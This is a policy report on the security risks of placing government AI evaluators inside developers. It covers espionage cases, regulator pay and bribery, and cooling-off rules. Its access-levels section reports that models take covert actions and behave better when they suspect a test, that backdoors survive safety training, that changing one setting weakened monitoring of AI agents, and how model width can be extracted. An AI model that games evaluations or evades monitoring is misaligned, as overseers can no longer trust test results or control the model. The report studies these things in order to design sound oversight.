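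Eccleston had been out of the commission for three years and no longer had access to misuse, but he was still useful to an attacker because he knew the people there and could sound like a colleague. A former AI regulator would have similar knowledge, including who at each developer handles the weights. Regulators have fallen for fake emails before. In 2014 the news site Nextgov reported, citing an inspector general's findings, that about 215 Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees had received an email designed to collect their passwords, and about a dozen had clicked on its link. The investigators traced the email's creator to a foreign country but did not publicly tie the email to a government.

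### The Federal Reserve adviser

John Rogers is the only person described here whom prosecutors accused of spying for a foreign state while an official at a regulator. He was a senior adviser in the Federal Reserve's Division of International Finance from 2010 to 2021. The Federal Reserve supervises banks and sets interest rates, but Rogers was an economist on the monetary side and did not inspect companies.

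According to *The Federal Reserve Economist Accused of Espionage for Beijing* (Wong and Timiraos, 2025), Rogers says the contact began in May 2013, when he was at a business forum in Shanghai and received an email from a man claiming to be a graduate student curious about the Federal Reserve. Rogers says he turned down an offer of payment but stayed in touch, and later accepted an invitation to visit China with all expenses paid.

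Prosecutors believe the man and others like him worked for Chinese intelligence. According to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted on Charges of Economic Espionage*, the indictment accuses Rogers of gathering restricted material from at least 2018, including economic data sets, deliberations about tariffs on China, briefing books for the bank's governors and information about forthcoming interest rate announcements. He allegedly sent files to his personal email or printed them before a trip, then went through the contents with his contacts in Chinese hotel rooms, at meetings they called "classes".

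Prosecutors said the former Federal Reserve adviser's rewards included help with university posts. In 2023, after he had left the Fed, a Chinese university paid him about $450,000 as a part-time professor. That August, he tried to get someone to email him two Fed spreadsheets, according to the indictment as reported in The Straits Times' *Ex-Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case*.

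FBI agents arrested Rogers in January 2025 and found more than $50,000 in cash at his home, which they said belonged to his wife. He pleaded not guilty. A magistrate judge kept him in jail as a flight risk, reasoning that Chinese operatives might help him escape, according to Radio Free Asia's *Former US Federal Reserve adviser pleads not guilty in spy case* (2025). The Chinese embassy called the accusation a complete fabrication.

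On 3 February 2026 a jury in Washington acquitted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, which carried up to 15 years. It convicted him of making false statements to investigators, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reported. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve's inspector general had asked him whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the institution, and he had answered "Never." On 15 July 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced him to 38 months. Prosecutors had asked for 60 months, and the defence for only the nearly 18 months he had already spent in custody. His lawyer, Jonathan Gitlen, was disappointed and said the sentence was much heavier than in similar cases.

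Jurors don't give reasons, so what the verdict established is a matter of inference. If the conviction rests on the word "Never", as the prosecutors' statements suggest, the jury must have been sure that Rogers had knowingly shared restricted information with somebody outside. It was not sure that he had conspired to steal trade secrets for China. The jury could have reached both findings if, for example, some jurors thought he was a vain or careless academic who did not understand whom he was dealing with, or if jurors doubted that the documents counted as trade secrets.

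The prosecutors have not changed their account. The Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison Term* describes a secret relationship from 2017 with an intelligence operative named Hummin Lee. It accuses Rogers of removing classification markings from documents and of knowing that Lee was writing reports for the Chinese government. The announcement leaves out the acquittal, so anyone who reads it alone would wrongly think that a court had found Rogers to be a spy.

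Rogers denied that he had knowingly helped Beijing. Before the trial, his lawyer complained that the indictment left out context, including that Rogers does not speak Chinese. People who knew his job told Wong and Timiraos that he would have been of limited value to China because he had no access to high-level decisions. Prosecutors argued that early knowledge of interest rates could be worth enormous sums to a government that held so much American debt. They put China's holdings at about $816 billion when they charged him and roughly $1.5 trillion when he was sentenced, perhaps because the figures refer to different years. They have not publicly identified a trade that China made using his information.

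Even on the interpretation most favorable to Rogers, he was an official with access to restricted material who spent years in contact with people his government considers spies. An internal investigator questioned him about it in 2020, he denied it, and he stayed in his job until 2021.

In July 2022 the Republican staff of the Senate's homeland security committee reported that Chinese officials had detained a Federal Reserve employee four times during a visit to Shanghai in 2019 and threatened the employee's family to get economic information. The staff also accused China of building a network of contacts inside the regional reserve banks. The evidence for that broader claim was largely circumstantial, and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chairman, objected strongly to it and to what it implied about the employees.

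### What the public record leaves out

| Case | Way in | How it came to light | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC email | Service account with administrator privileges | Unusual account activity | Unknown |
| Treasury | Stolen key to a remote support service | The supplier told the department | Chinese state hackers, according to the US government |
| SEC filing system | Software flaw | SEC staff found the flaw, and a year later the trading | Criminals, according to prosecutors |
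| OPCW | Attempt on Wi-Fi from a parked car | Dutch intelligence caught the team | Russian military intelligence |
| Eccleston | Former employee approached an embassy | FBI sting | Eccleston, who pleaded guilty |
| Rogers | Academic contacts and paid trips | Inspector general questioned him; the reason is not public | Rogers, convicted only of false statements |

The largest known losses came through office systems, which gives governments reason to worry about email. Nobody in the table was an inspector working at a company's premises, but these cases are not enough to show that embedded regulators are fairly safe.

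Logs record which account opened which mailbox, and suppliers watch for misuse of their own products. Mortgage Professional America's *Major banks restrict data sharing after OCC cyber breach* reports that Microsoft, not the OCC, discovered the intruder at the OCC. An official who describes a document from memory over dinner leaves no such record. If investigators are much better at finding hackers than at finding recruited officials, the known cases will overrepresent hackers.

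Three of the intrusions in the table led to the loss of files, and one official, Rogers, probably passed on restricted information. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators eventually discover half of all such intrusions but only one in ten officials who leak to a foreign service. There would then be about six intrusions and ten leaking officials in total. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so leaking officials could be more or less common than intrusions of this kind.

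The known cases are also skewed toward countries that disclose them. American law required the OCC to tell Congress about its breach, and American prosecutors publish indictments. Many governments would keep such breaches and charges secret. An intelligence agency that catches a spy may also prefer to feed him false information or quietly send him home. Five of the six cases are American, probably at least as much because of these disclosure rules as because of whom foreign spies chose to target.

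We can't calculate how often spies target regulators, because there is no count of regulators who were never targeted. The United States has posted resident inspectors to nuclear plants since the late 1970s and has kept examiners inside its largest banks for decades. If none of them ever spied for a foreign state, that would be evidence that such posts can be safe. The absence of a public conviction is much weaker evidence, and it's unclear how hard anyone has looked. Cases of inspectors who secretly worked for their own governments can't replace this missing evidence, because those governments had chosen and briefed them.

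Still, these cases show that a regulator can be a target because of what it knows about others. The Treasury hackers reached offices that held other people's confidential filings, and the GRU spent money and risked exposure to target inspectors. The cases also suggest that regulators often fail to notice when they are targeted, since outsiders alerted the Treasury, the OPCW and apparently the OCC.

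### How far this carries over to AI weights

The OCC case applies almost directly to the documents that AI regulators hold. A testing institute that emails reports of a developer's security weaknesses among its staff has the same problem the OCC had, even if the model weights stay secure. The developer may also learn about a theft late, as the banks did. An AI regulator could reduce this risk without giving up any oversight, for example by reading such reports on the developer's own system and keeping no copy.

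The Treasury case is most relevant if officials access a model through a login. Hackers who control an official's workstation can generally do whatever the official can do from it. If the official is testing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, the hackers could query that model too. They could not copy the weights this way unless the official's account allowed it.

None of the stolen material resembled model weights. If the OCC's 150,000 emails averaged 100 kilobytes each with attachments, which is only a guess, they would total 15 gigabytes, or about one-seventieth of a 1-terabyte model. How long the intruder had access is more worrying than how much was taken. Copying a terabyte at 1 megabit per second takes about three months. An intruder who stayed hidden for nine months, the shorter estimate for the OCC, could copy the model almost three times.

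Although the espionage charge against Rogers was rejected, the method prosecutors alleged would suit AI better than central banking. AI researchers move between universities, companies and government institutes, and an invitation to give a paid lecture abroad is unremarkable. Prosecutors accused Rogers of carrying printouts, but a knowledgeable official could teach a class on a developer's training methods from memory. Money may have helped in his case, though flattery and a professorship seem to have mattered too.

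Past cases probably understate how hard foreign intelligence services would try to recruit regulators inside AI developers. A bank's examination report is of some interest to a rival state, and advance word of an interest rate decision might make it some money, but the weights of the best AI model would be worth far more. Intelligence services have a limited number of skilled people and tend to send them where the reward is greatest. Rogers and the OCC examiners never had access to anything as valuable as those weights, so a clean record among resident bank examiners, if there is one, would be only modest reassurance about officials who can copy a model.

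## Does low public pay make regulators easier to recruit?

Low public pay probably makes regulators a little easier to recruit as spies, but the size of the pay gap is a poor guide to how much. A government tester earns a fraction of what a frontier developer would pay for similar work, but studies of spies and corrupt officials give only weak support to the idea that higher pay keeps people honest. The chance of getting caught and what the official would lose seem to matter more. Low pay probably does more harm by shrinking the pool of applicants and shortening the time that hires stay.

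### What governments and developers pay

CAISI, the American testing centre, offered technical staff $121,785 to $197,200 a year in February 2026, according to a job site's copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The top figure is the legal maximum salary on the federal government's main pay scale.

Britain adds a "technical allowance" to its testers' ordinary civil service salaries. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, gives a pay range of £65,000 to £145,000, of which the allowance makes up between about two-fifths and half. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension.

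The EU's AI Office expects to hire about 40 contract staff in 2027, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which lists no salaries. Another Commission vacancy, in a copy from May 2026, lists basic pay for the same staff group at €4,449 to €5,034 a month before tax, though recruits with long experience can start on a higher grade. The office offered its lead scientific adviser much more in late 2024, about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024).

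In January 2026, a technical post at Anthropic carried a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000, plus stock. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, probably does the work closest to CAISI's. In April 2026, the job board Jobera listed a research engineer post on the team at $320,000 to $850,000, so the lowest salary was $122,800 above the top of CAISI's range.

British company law requires OpenAI's London subsidiary to publish accounts, which list wages separately from share-based pay. In 2025 the subsidiary had 110 staff on average and spent £87.4 million on wages and £167.8 million on share-based pay, according to a report in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026).

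| Employer and role | Date | Yearly salary | Yearly stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, technical staff | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, researchers and engineers | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | None |
| EU AI Office, contract specialist at entry grade | May 2026 | €53,388–€60,408 | None |
| Anthropic, technical post | January 2026 | $340,000–$425,000 | Yes, amount not stated |
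| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team engineer | April 2026 | $320,000–$850,000 | Not stated |
| OpenAI UK, average of all staff | 2025 | About £794,000 | About £1.5 million |

The OpenAI average covers a wide range of pay. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* points out that the London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff, who presumably earn much less than the leading researchers. The stock figure is an accounting cost, and no employee received that sum in cash. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains that until OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, its staff can in practice sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale.

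Even so, the London office isn't an outlier. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees worldwide in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Because that figure covers total compensation, the £794,000 or the Red Team range is a fairer comparison with a government salary. On salary alone, the average OpenAI employee in London earns more than five times as much as the best-paid British government tester in the table.

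### How low pay could become a security risk

Low pay could lead to bribery, resentment, weaker hiring or high turnover. A pay rise would affect each of these differently, so it helps to consider them separately.

A resentful official may want revenge or recognition more than money. Embedding could make resentment worse, because the official would spend every day beside people who do similar work for several times the salary. Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez (*Inequality at Work*, 2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than the median for their unit became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median became no happier. Looking for another job is very different from spying, but the study suggests that a modest pay rise would do little to reduce resentment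 if the people working beside the official still earned a million dollars.

Hiring difficulties are easier to document. NIST advertised the CAISI post under a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", and used the same power to hire for a specialist post in cyberattacks. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, partly for the pay. An agency with two qualified applicants will find it harder to reject one over an odd gap in their history than an agency with twenty. An agency with few applicants may also hire people who can't tell when a developer, or someone who befriends them at a conference, is misleading them.

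Economists disagree about how low pay affects the honesty of applicants. It might put off people who care mostly about money, leaving those who believe in the work. The British institute's team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, most of whom presumably took a large pay cut. Or low pay might appeal most to people who plan to make up the difference dishonestly, a possibility explored in Besley and McLaren's *Taxes and Bribery* (1993). The best experiment on public recruitment, reported in Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi's *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), gives some reason to pay more. A Mexican government programme advertised the same job at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher wage attracted more able applicants, who were no less committed to public service. The pay gap between CAISI and Anthropic is much wider, so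 the result may not apply there.

Besides low pay, the risk of being removed over industry ties may discourage researchers from joining the government. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic stock to become CAISI's director in 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

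High turnover increases the number of people who know the secrets. If an office keeps 50 technical posts filled and people stay for five years on average, about 150 people will have worked there after a decade. If they stay for two years, the number is about 300. Former officials can still describe what they saw, and Charles Eccleston, a dismissed regulator, offered his knowledge to a foreign government years after he lost his job. Short stays are partly deliberate. Under its notice, NIST can extend the CAISI appointment up to four years, and the AI Office's contracts start at one year and can't exceed six in total.

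### The price of a bribe

Gary Becker and George Stigler set out the standard economic argument about pay and bribery in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). They reasoned that an official with a well-paid job has something to lose, so a briber must offer more.

In a simple version, an official receives an offer of *b* dollars. The chance of being caught is *p*. An official who is caught loses future earnings worth *L* and suffers other penalties, such as prison, that are as bad as losing *F* dollars. A risk-neutral official, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, accepts if

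*b* > *p*(*L* + *F*).

The right-hand side is the lowest bribe the regulator would accept. If investigators also confiscate the bribe from anyone they catch, the threshold rises to *p*(*L* + *F*)/(1 − *p*), which is a quarter higher when *p* is 0.2.

If *p* is 0.2 and an official who is caught must take another job that pays $40,000 a year less for ten years, the $400,000 loss adds $80,000 to the price of the bribe. If the official also planned to move to a developer later, for ten years at $1 million a year more than they could otherwise earn, and exposure would make this impossible, that adds another $2 million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real value of *p*.

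| What the official would lose | Total loss | Added to the bribe if *p* = 0.2 | Added if *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 a year for ten years | $400,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| A developer career worth $1 million a year for ten years | $10 million | $2 million | $200,000 |
| A one-in-four chance of that career | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |

The developer career would be worth less to an official who has to wait for it. If it starts in ten years and the official discounts the future at 5% a year, it adds about $950,000 to the bribe instead of $2 million, which is still far more than the public salary adds.

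The high private salaries that make public pay look poor can therefore also deter officials from taking bribes, but only if being caught closes off those better-paid jobs. *L* measures what the official loses compared with their next-best option, and an AI expert whom CAISI dismissed for ordinary misconduct might triple their salary within a month, so dismissal alone would not deter them. A public conviction for espionage would certainly end a career at an American developer, but a quiet resignation might not, particularly if the agency kept its suspicions secret to protect an investigation and the developer never heard of them. Governments could strengthen the deterrent at little expense by telling developers when an official has left over a serious security breach.

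Short contracts further weaken the effect of public pay. An official with four years left and $40,000 a year to lose has only $160,000 at stake, which adds $32,000 to the bribe. In the last year of the contract, the official has $40,000 at stake, which adds $8,000.

Under the model, a government could achieve little by raising salaries alone. An extra $200,000 a year for ten years would add $400,000 to the price, while the weights of a leading AI model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A state that wanted the weights badly enough could pay any price in the table. But intelligence services have usually paid much less than a secret was worth to them. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer whose information led to the deaths of several Soviet agents working for the United States, received about $2.5 million over nine years, an exceptional sum. A threshold of $2 million would therefore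 probably discourage some offers.

Prison probably deters officials more than lost pay does. If an official would give up $5 million to avoid a long sentence, and the probability of detection (*p*) is 0.2, the threat of prison adds $1 million to the smallest bribe they would accept. That is more than twelve times what the $40,000 salary loss adds. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the minimum bribe, whatever the official earns.

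This reasoning assumes that the official recognises the offer as a bribe and weighs it up. Recruiters have good reason to prevent that. For John Rogers, the former Federal Reserve adviser, contact allegedly began with an academic's questions and continued with paid trips. An official who thinks they are only giving a lecture won't compare the fee with ten years of lost earnings.

### What motivated known spies?

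The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Defense Department, has kept a database of American spies for decades. Its 2008 study by Katherine Herbig, *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, covered 173 people from 1947 to 2007. Many had more than one motive. Money was the most common during the Cold War, but after 1990 divided loyalties, usually an attachment to another country or cause, became more common. Other motives included resentment of an employer, the wish to please someone and the excitement of spying.

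Spying seldom paid well. According to Herbig, about 80% of those who began spying after 1990 received no money. That doesn't show that 80% had no interest in money, because while some spied out of conviction, the authorities caught others before they were paid, often in undercover operations like the one that caught Eccleston.

When money did matter, a sudden need for it often seems to have mattered more than a low salary. Ames earned a comfortable government salary in 1985, but he was going through an expensive divorce and had run up debts. He asked the Soviet embassy for $50,000, roughly what he thought he needed. A pay rise might have prevented this, but so might a loan or a colleague who noticed his money trouble. This risk is also why vetting officers look at debts.

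The PERSEREC studies cover only people whom the authorities identified as spies, so they can't show how spies' pay compared with that of colleagues in similar posts who did not spy. If nearly everyone in the intelligence agencies earned about the same, the database would not show even a strong effect of pay. The subjects also had a strong incentive to describe their motives in the way that would help them most in court.

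Few known cases involve regulators. Rogers worked at the Federal Reserve Board, which sets its own salaries and pays better than most of the federal government. His conviction for lying about whether he passed on restricted information suggests that he did. If so, good public pay did not prevent it.

### Does higher pay reduce corruption?

There is more evidence on how pay affects ordinary corruption than on how it affects espionage, but it is mixed. In *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) compared developing countries and found less corruption in those that paid civil servants well relative to factory workers. They found no such link over time within each country. That may be because pay takes years to affect behaviour, or because well-run countries both pay better and have less corruption for other reasons. They also estimated that ending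 corruption through pay alone would require very large rises.

Ghana came close to testing this directly when it roughly doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to stop officers from taking bribes on the roads. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2015) uses records of bribes from more than 2,100 truck journeys in West Africa, covering about 45,000 occasions when an official could have asked for money. It compares the change in bribery among Ghana's police with the change among customs officers in Ghana and police in neighbouring Burkina Faso, whose pay had not risen in the same way. The Ghanaian police tried harder to collect bribes after the pay rise and took more money in total.

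This result may not refute Becker and Stigler, because their argument requires some chance of dismissal. If *p* is close to zero, as it may have been for a policeman at a Ghanaian roadblock, doubling *L* has almost no effect. That explains why bribery might not fall, but not why it rose. Perhaps the officers' superiors or relatives expected a larger share once salaries went up, or higher pay made the officers think their time was worth more.

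*The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003), a study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires, supports the view that higher pay reduces corruption only when officials also risk being caught. It tracked the prices hospitals paid for simple supplies such as rubbing alcohol, where an unusually high price suggests a kickback. Prices fell by about 15% when the city began collecting and comparing them. At the height of the crackdown, when everyone expected corruption to be caught, hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers did not pay noticeably lower prices. Later, when officers expected less checking but still some, higher wages were associated with lower prices.

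An AI regulator's position is very different from either case. A roadside bribe is small and frequent, and the officer knows exactly how it works. A foreign service might approach an official once in a career, and the official would risk decades in prison by accepting. The studies still suggest that a testing centre that can't tell which official opened which file would probably reduce bribery more by keeping good logs than by raising pay.

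### Special pay scales

The argument for better pay is stronger if the aim is to recruit good people and keep them. American financial regulators already have their own pay scales. In 1989 Congress let the federal bank regulators set salaries outside the main government scale and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. The SEC got similar freedom only in 2002. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had reported that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover then fell, but the dot-com crash had also made private jobs scarcer, so it's hard to say how much the higher salaries contributed.

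Raising the pay of 50 technical staff by $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is as much as CAISI's entire current budget. Matching Anthropic's average compensation would cost several times more. But Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or about $10 million every 13 hours. The OCC covers its costs with fees from the banks it supervises, and an AI regulator could charge developers in the same way. The fees would need to be compulsory and fixed in advance, or the regulator would depend on the goodwill of the companies it inspects.

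No public pay scale is likely to keep up with the developers for long. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI expected its stock compensation to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. Pay for safety work has risen too. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* mentions a head of preparedness job paying $555,000 a year plus stock. In London, the British institute competes with Google DeepMind, which employs around 2,000 people in Britain. Senior AI engineers at Google there can earn well over £1 million in total pay, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

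A regulator doesn't have to match those packages, because it offers work that developers can't. The British institute advertises access to several companies' unreleased models and direct influence on government. Its allowance roughly doubles the pay of its most senior researchers, which may be enough for people who want the job but have financial commitments such as a mortgage. The advertised pay range for federal testers in the United States includes no comparable supplement, so CAISI probably has more to gain from a special pay scale.

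### Deferred pay and secondments

Becker and Stigler pointed out that the threat of dismissal fades as an official nears retirement. They proposed holding back part of the official's pay until the end of an honest career, as a bond that the official forfeits for taking bribes. A pension can serve as this bond, and American law already takes away the federal pension of anyone convicted of espionage or certain other national security offences.

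The threat of losing a pension is a weak deterrent for someone who stays four years. The British institute contributes about £21,600 a year for its best-paid staff, so even if all of it could be forfeited, only about £86,000 would be at risk after four years. A government could instead put $50,000 a year into an account for each tester and release it five years after they leave, provided that they had kept the secrets. After four years the account would hold $200,000, which adds $40,000 to the price of a bribe when *p* is 0.2. That increase is modest, but the money would still be at stake after the tester had left, when the threat of losing the job no longer works. The scheme would have to come on top of the salary, because an applicant who already thinks the pay is too low won't be pleased to wait nine years for some of it.

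Secondments, in which an employer temporarily lends someone to the government, avoid some of the pay problem because the employer can keep paying their salary. CAISI brings in experts through guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations as well as ordinary hiring, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. A researcher on loan from a university also has a career to return to, and would lose it if caught spying.

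Borrowing staff from developers would solve the pay problem but create a worse one, because a Google employee on loan to a regulator might read about weaknesses in OpenAI's security and then go back to Google. The main American law on such exchanges covers universities, state and local governments and certain non-profit bodies, but not commercial companies. Excluding companies seems right for a post with access to several developers' secrets, although it rules out many of the people who best understand the newest models. Secondments also end, usually within a few years, so they add to the number of former insiders.

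### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars people who leave a post from working for certain employers for a set time. It is usually meant to stop companies from rewarding friendly regulators with jobs. The best-known American example followed a scandal at Riggs Bank, which had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs had gone to work for the bank in 2002. Two years later, Congress barred senior examiners from taking paid work for a bank within a year of leaving government if they had been its senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. Anyone who breaks the rule can be fined up to $250,000 or banned from the industry for up to five years.

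Studies disagree about whether the prospect of a private job makes regulators lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The results may differ because the employers wanted different things. A law firm benefits from knowing how a tough prosecutor thinks, but a patent applicant benefits from a lenient examiner, and an AI developer waiting for test results seems closer to the applicant's position.

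A cooling-off period for AI regulators would also keep one developer's methods from quickly reaching another. Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect developers' intellectual property from embedded evaluators, along with supervision and limits on what evaluators can take off the premises. Some knowledge of these methods goes out of date within months, so a year's delay would remove much, but not all, of the benefit of hiring someone for it.

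A wait could cost recruits a lot of money. The bank rule covers only the bank that the examiner supervised, so an examiner can join a competitor the next day. CAISI has agreements with five developers, and a tester who had worked on models from all of them would be shut out of most of the industry. Someone who expected to earn $1 million a year would lose that much during a one-year wait, minus whatever they could earn elsewhere. The government could pay their old salary during the wait, up to $197,200 for a CAISI tester, but they would still be about $800,000 short. Someone who had already chosen public service might tolerate a one-year wait, but a two-year wait would probably put off many good applicants because the field changes so quickly.

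A ban on working for developers also weakens security, because the prospect of a developer career deters bribery only if it is realistic. In the earlier example, if *p* is 0.2, a one-year ban removes $1 million of the ten-year total and lowers the price of a bribe by $200,000. A permanent ban would lower it by the full $2 million. A short ban that covers only the developers an official inspected most recently therefore looks better than a long ban that covers the whole industry.

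A foreign service could still offer a former official a lecture fee or a professorship abroad, as a Chinese university did after Rogers left the Federal Reserve. Rules on work for foreign employers could be much stricter without deterring applicants, since few plan to work for a foreign government. American law already restricts former intelligence employees who held sensitive posts from working for foreign governments. Extending those restrictions to people who have had inside access to several AI developers would burden honest officials very little. The rule would need to cover universities and companies that a foreign state controls, as well as unpaid visits with generous expenses, because a recruiter is unlikely to disclose an intelligence service's involvement.

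## How does the kind of access change the risk?

An official who can only send questions to a model can leak its answers. One who can read its internal workings can help a rival imitate it, one who can alter it could sabotage it, and one who holds a copy can give the whole model away. But deeper access lets a regulator check more, so it can't just ask for as little as possible. The risk of theft also depends heavily on where the official works and what can leave the building.

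### From asking questions to holding a copy

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make access agreements clearer. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

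At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, which researchers call black-box access. Unlike a customer, the evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), try versions saved during training, use a version without safety training, and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. They have at least 20 business days. In that time they can discover that a model will explain how to make a weapon once its safeguards are gone, but they can't show that a model is unable to do so, because nobody can try every question.

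AL2, or grey-box access, also lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data and see some of its internal numbers, including how likely it was to choose each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only answers needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities can estimate the danger from far fewer attempts.

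Government testers have already had some of this access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes details of how their safeguards worked, the weaknesses they knew about, and scores from the filters. The January paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for developers and unlikely to pose significant security risks. That seems right about the risk to the model weights, but a list of known weaknesses in a model's safeguards would be useful to a foreign intelligence service even without the weights.

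Those word probabilities can also reveal the model's width, which is the number of values, *d*, in the internal list it uses to choose each word. The model turns that list into a score for every word in its vocabulary, using the same fixed table each time, so the lists of scores can vary in only about *d* independent ways, however many questions someone asks. If *d* is 8,000, an evaluator who collects a little over 8,000 complete lists of scores can count those ways and learn the width. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of analysis in 2024 to recover part of a commercial model.

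AL3, or white-box access, lets the evaluator see all of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. They also see the gradients, which show how the answer would change if those numbers or the weights changed. The developer also provides detailed information about its training data, full internal test reports and its rules on which employees can access what. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though OpenAI's November agreements may have changed that.

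The best argument for looking inside a model is that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers deleted passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An evaluator who can only ask questions can't edit a model's reasoning in this way.

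A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of this unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo Research sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, but these figures came from Anthropic's analysis. They make a clean result less reassuring when a regulator can only question the model.

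Access to a model's internals can also help an overseer find sabotage. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) explain in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that patterns in a model's gradients can reveal a backdoor even if the evaluator never sees the training code. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, so a regulator who can't look inside the model would struggle to notice that another insider had tampered with it.

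None of this requires the official to possess the weights. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator runs any analysis they like on the developer's system without copying the model. The label AL3 doesn't make clear whether access includes the weights. The January paper's list for AL3 covers activations and gradients, while Hurel and colleagues use the same label for access that includes the weights. An agreement that promised a regulator "AL3" could therefore let them study a model or read out the entire weights file.

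An overseer who holds a copy of the model can ask it questions based on classified intelligence without showing them to the developer, know that nobody has swapped the model between tests, and repeat a test after the developer has withdrawn the model. Few inspections need any of this, and holding a copy leaves the government with a file that the developer can't switch off.

### The power to change a model

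The three access levels combine permission to inspect a model with permission to change it. AL2 allows further training, which changes the model's weights, but only AL3 gives access to the rest of the internals. A regulator's access agreement would do better to treat the two permissions separately.

Overseers have good reason to want some power to change a model. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and overseers can train the model further to see how easily someone could bring that ability back. An evaluator can also compare a model's safety before and after a developer adapts it for a new task.

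But the same power also makes sabotage possible. Researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained backdoors into models and reported in 2024 that standard safety training did not remove them. A developer that discovered tampering late might have to go back to an earlier version of the model and lose the training done since.

The developer can give the official a separate copy of the model to alter on the developer's servers, then delete it after the test. The official's account should have no permission to release anything to customers. Before release, the developer can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes completely if even one number in the file changes. If the fingerprint matches the one recorded at the end of training, nobody has altered the file since. This check doesn't detect tampering during training.

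Someone can do serious damage without accessing the weights. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the company's systems misclassify the activity of its AI agents, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. An official allowed to edit settings could have hidden an attack this way. Officials' access should therefore be read-only for a developer's settings and monitoring tools as well as its models.

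### RUSI's ratings

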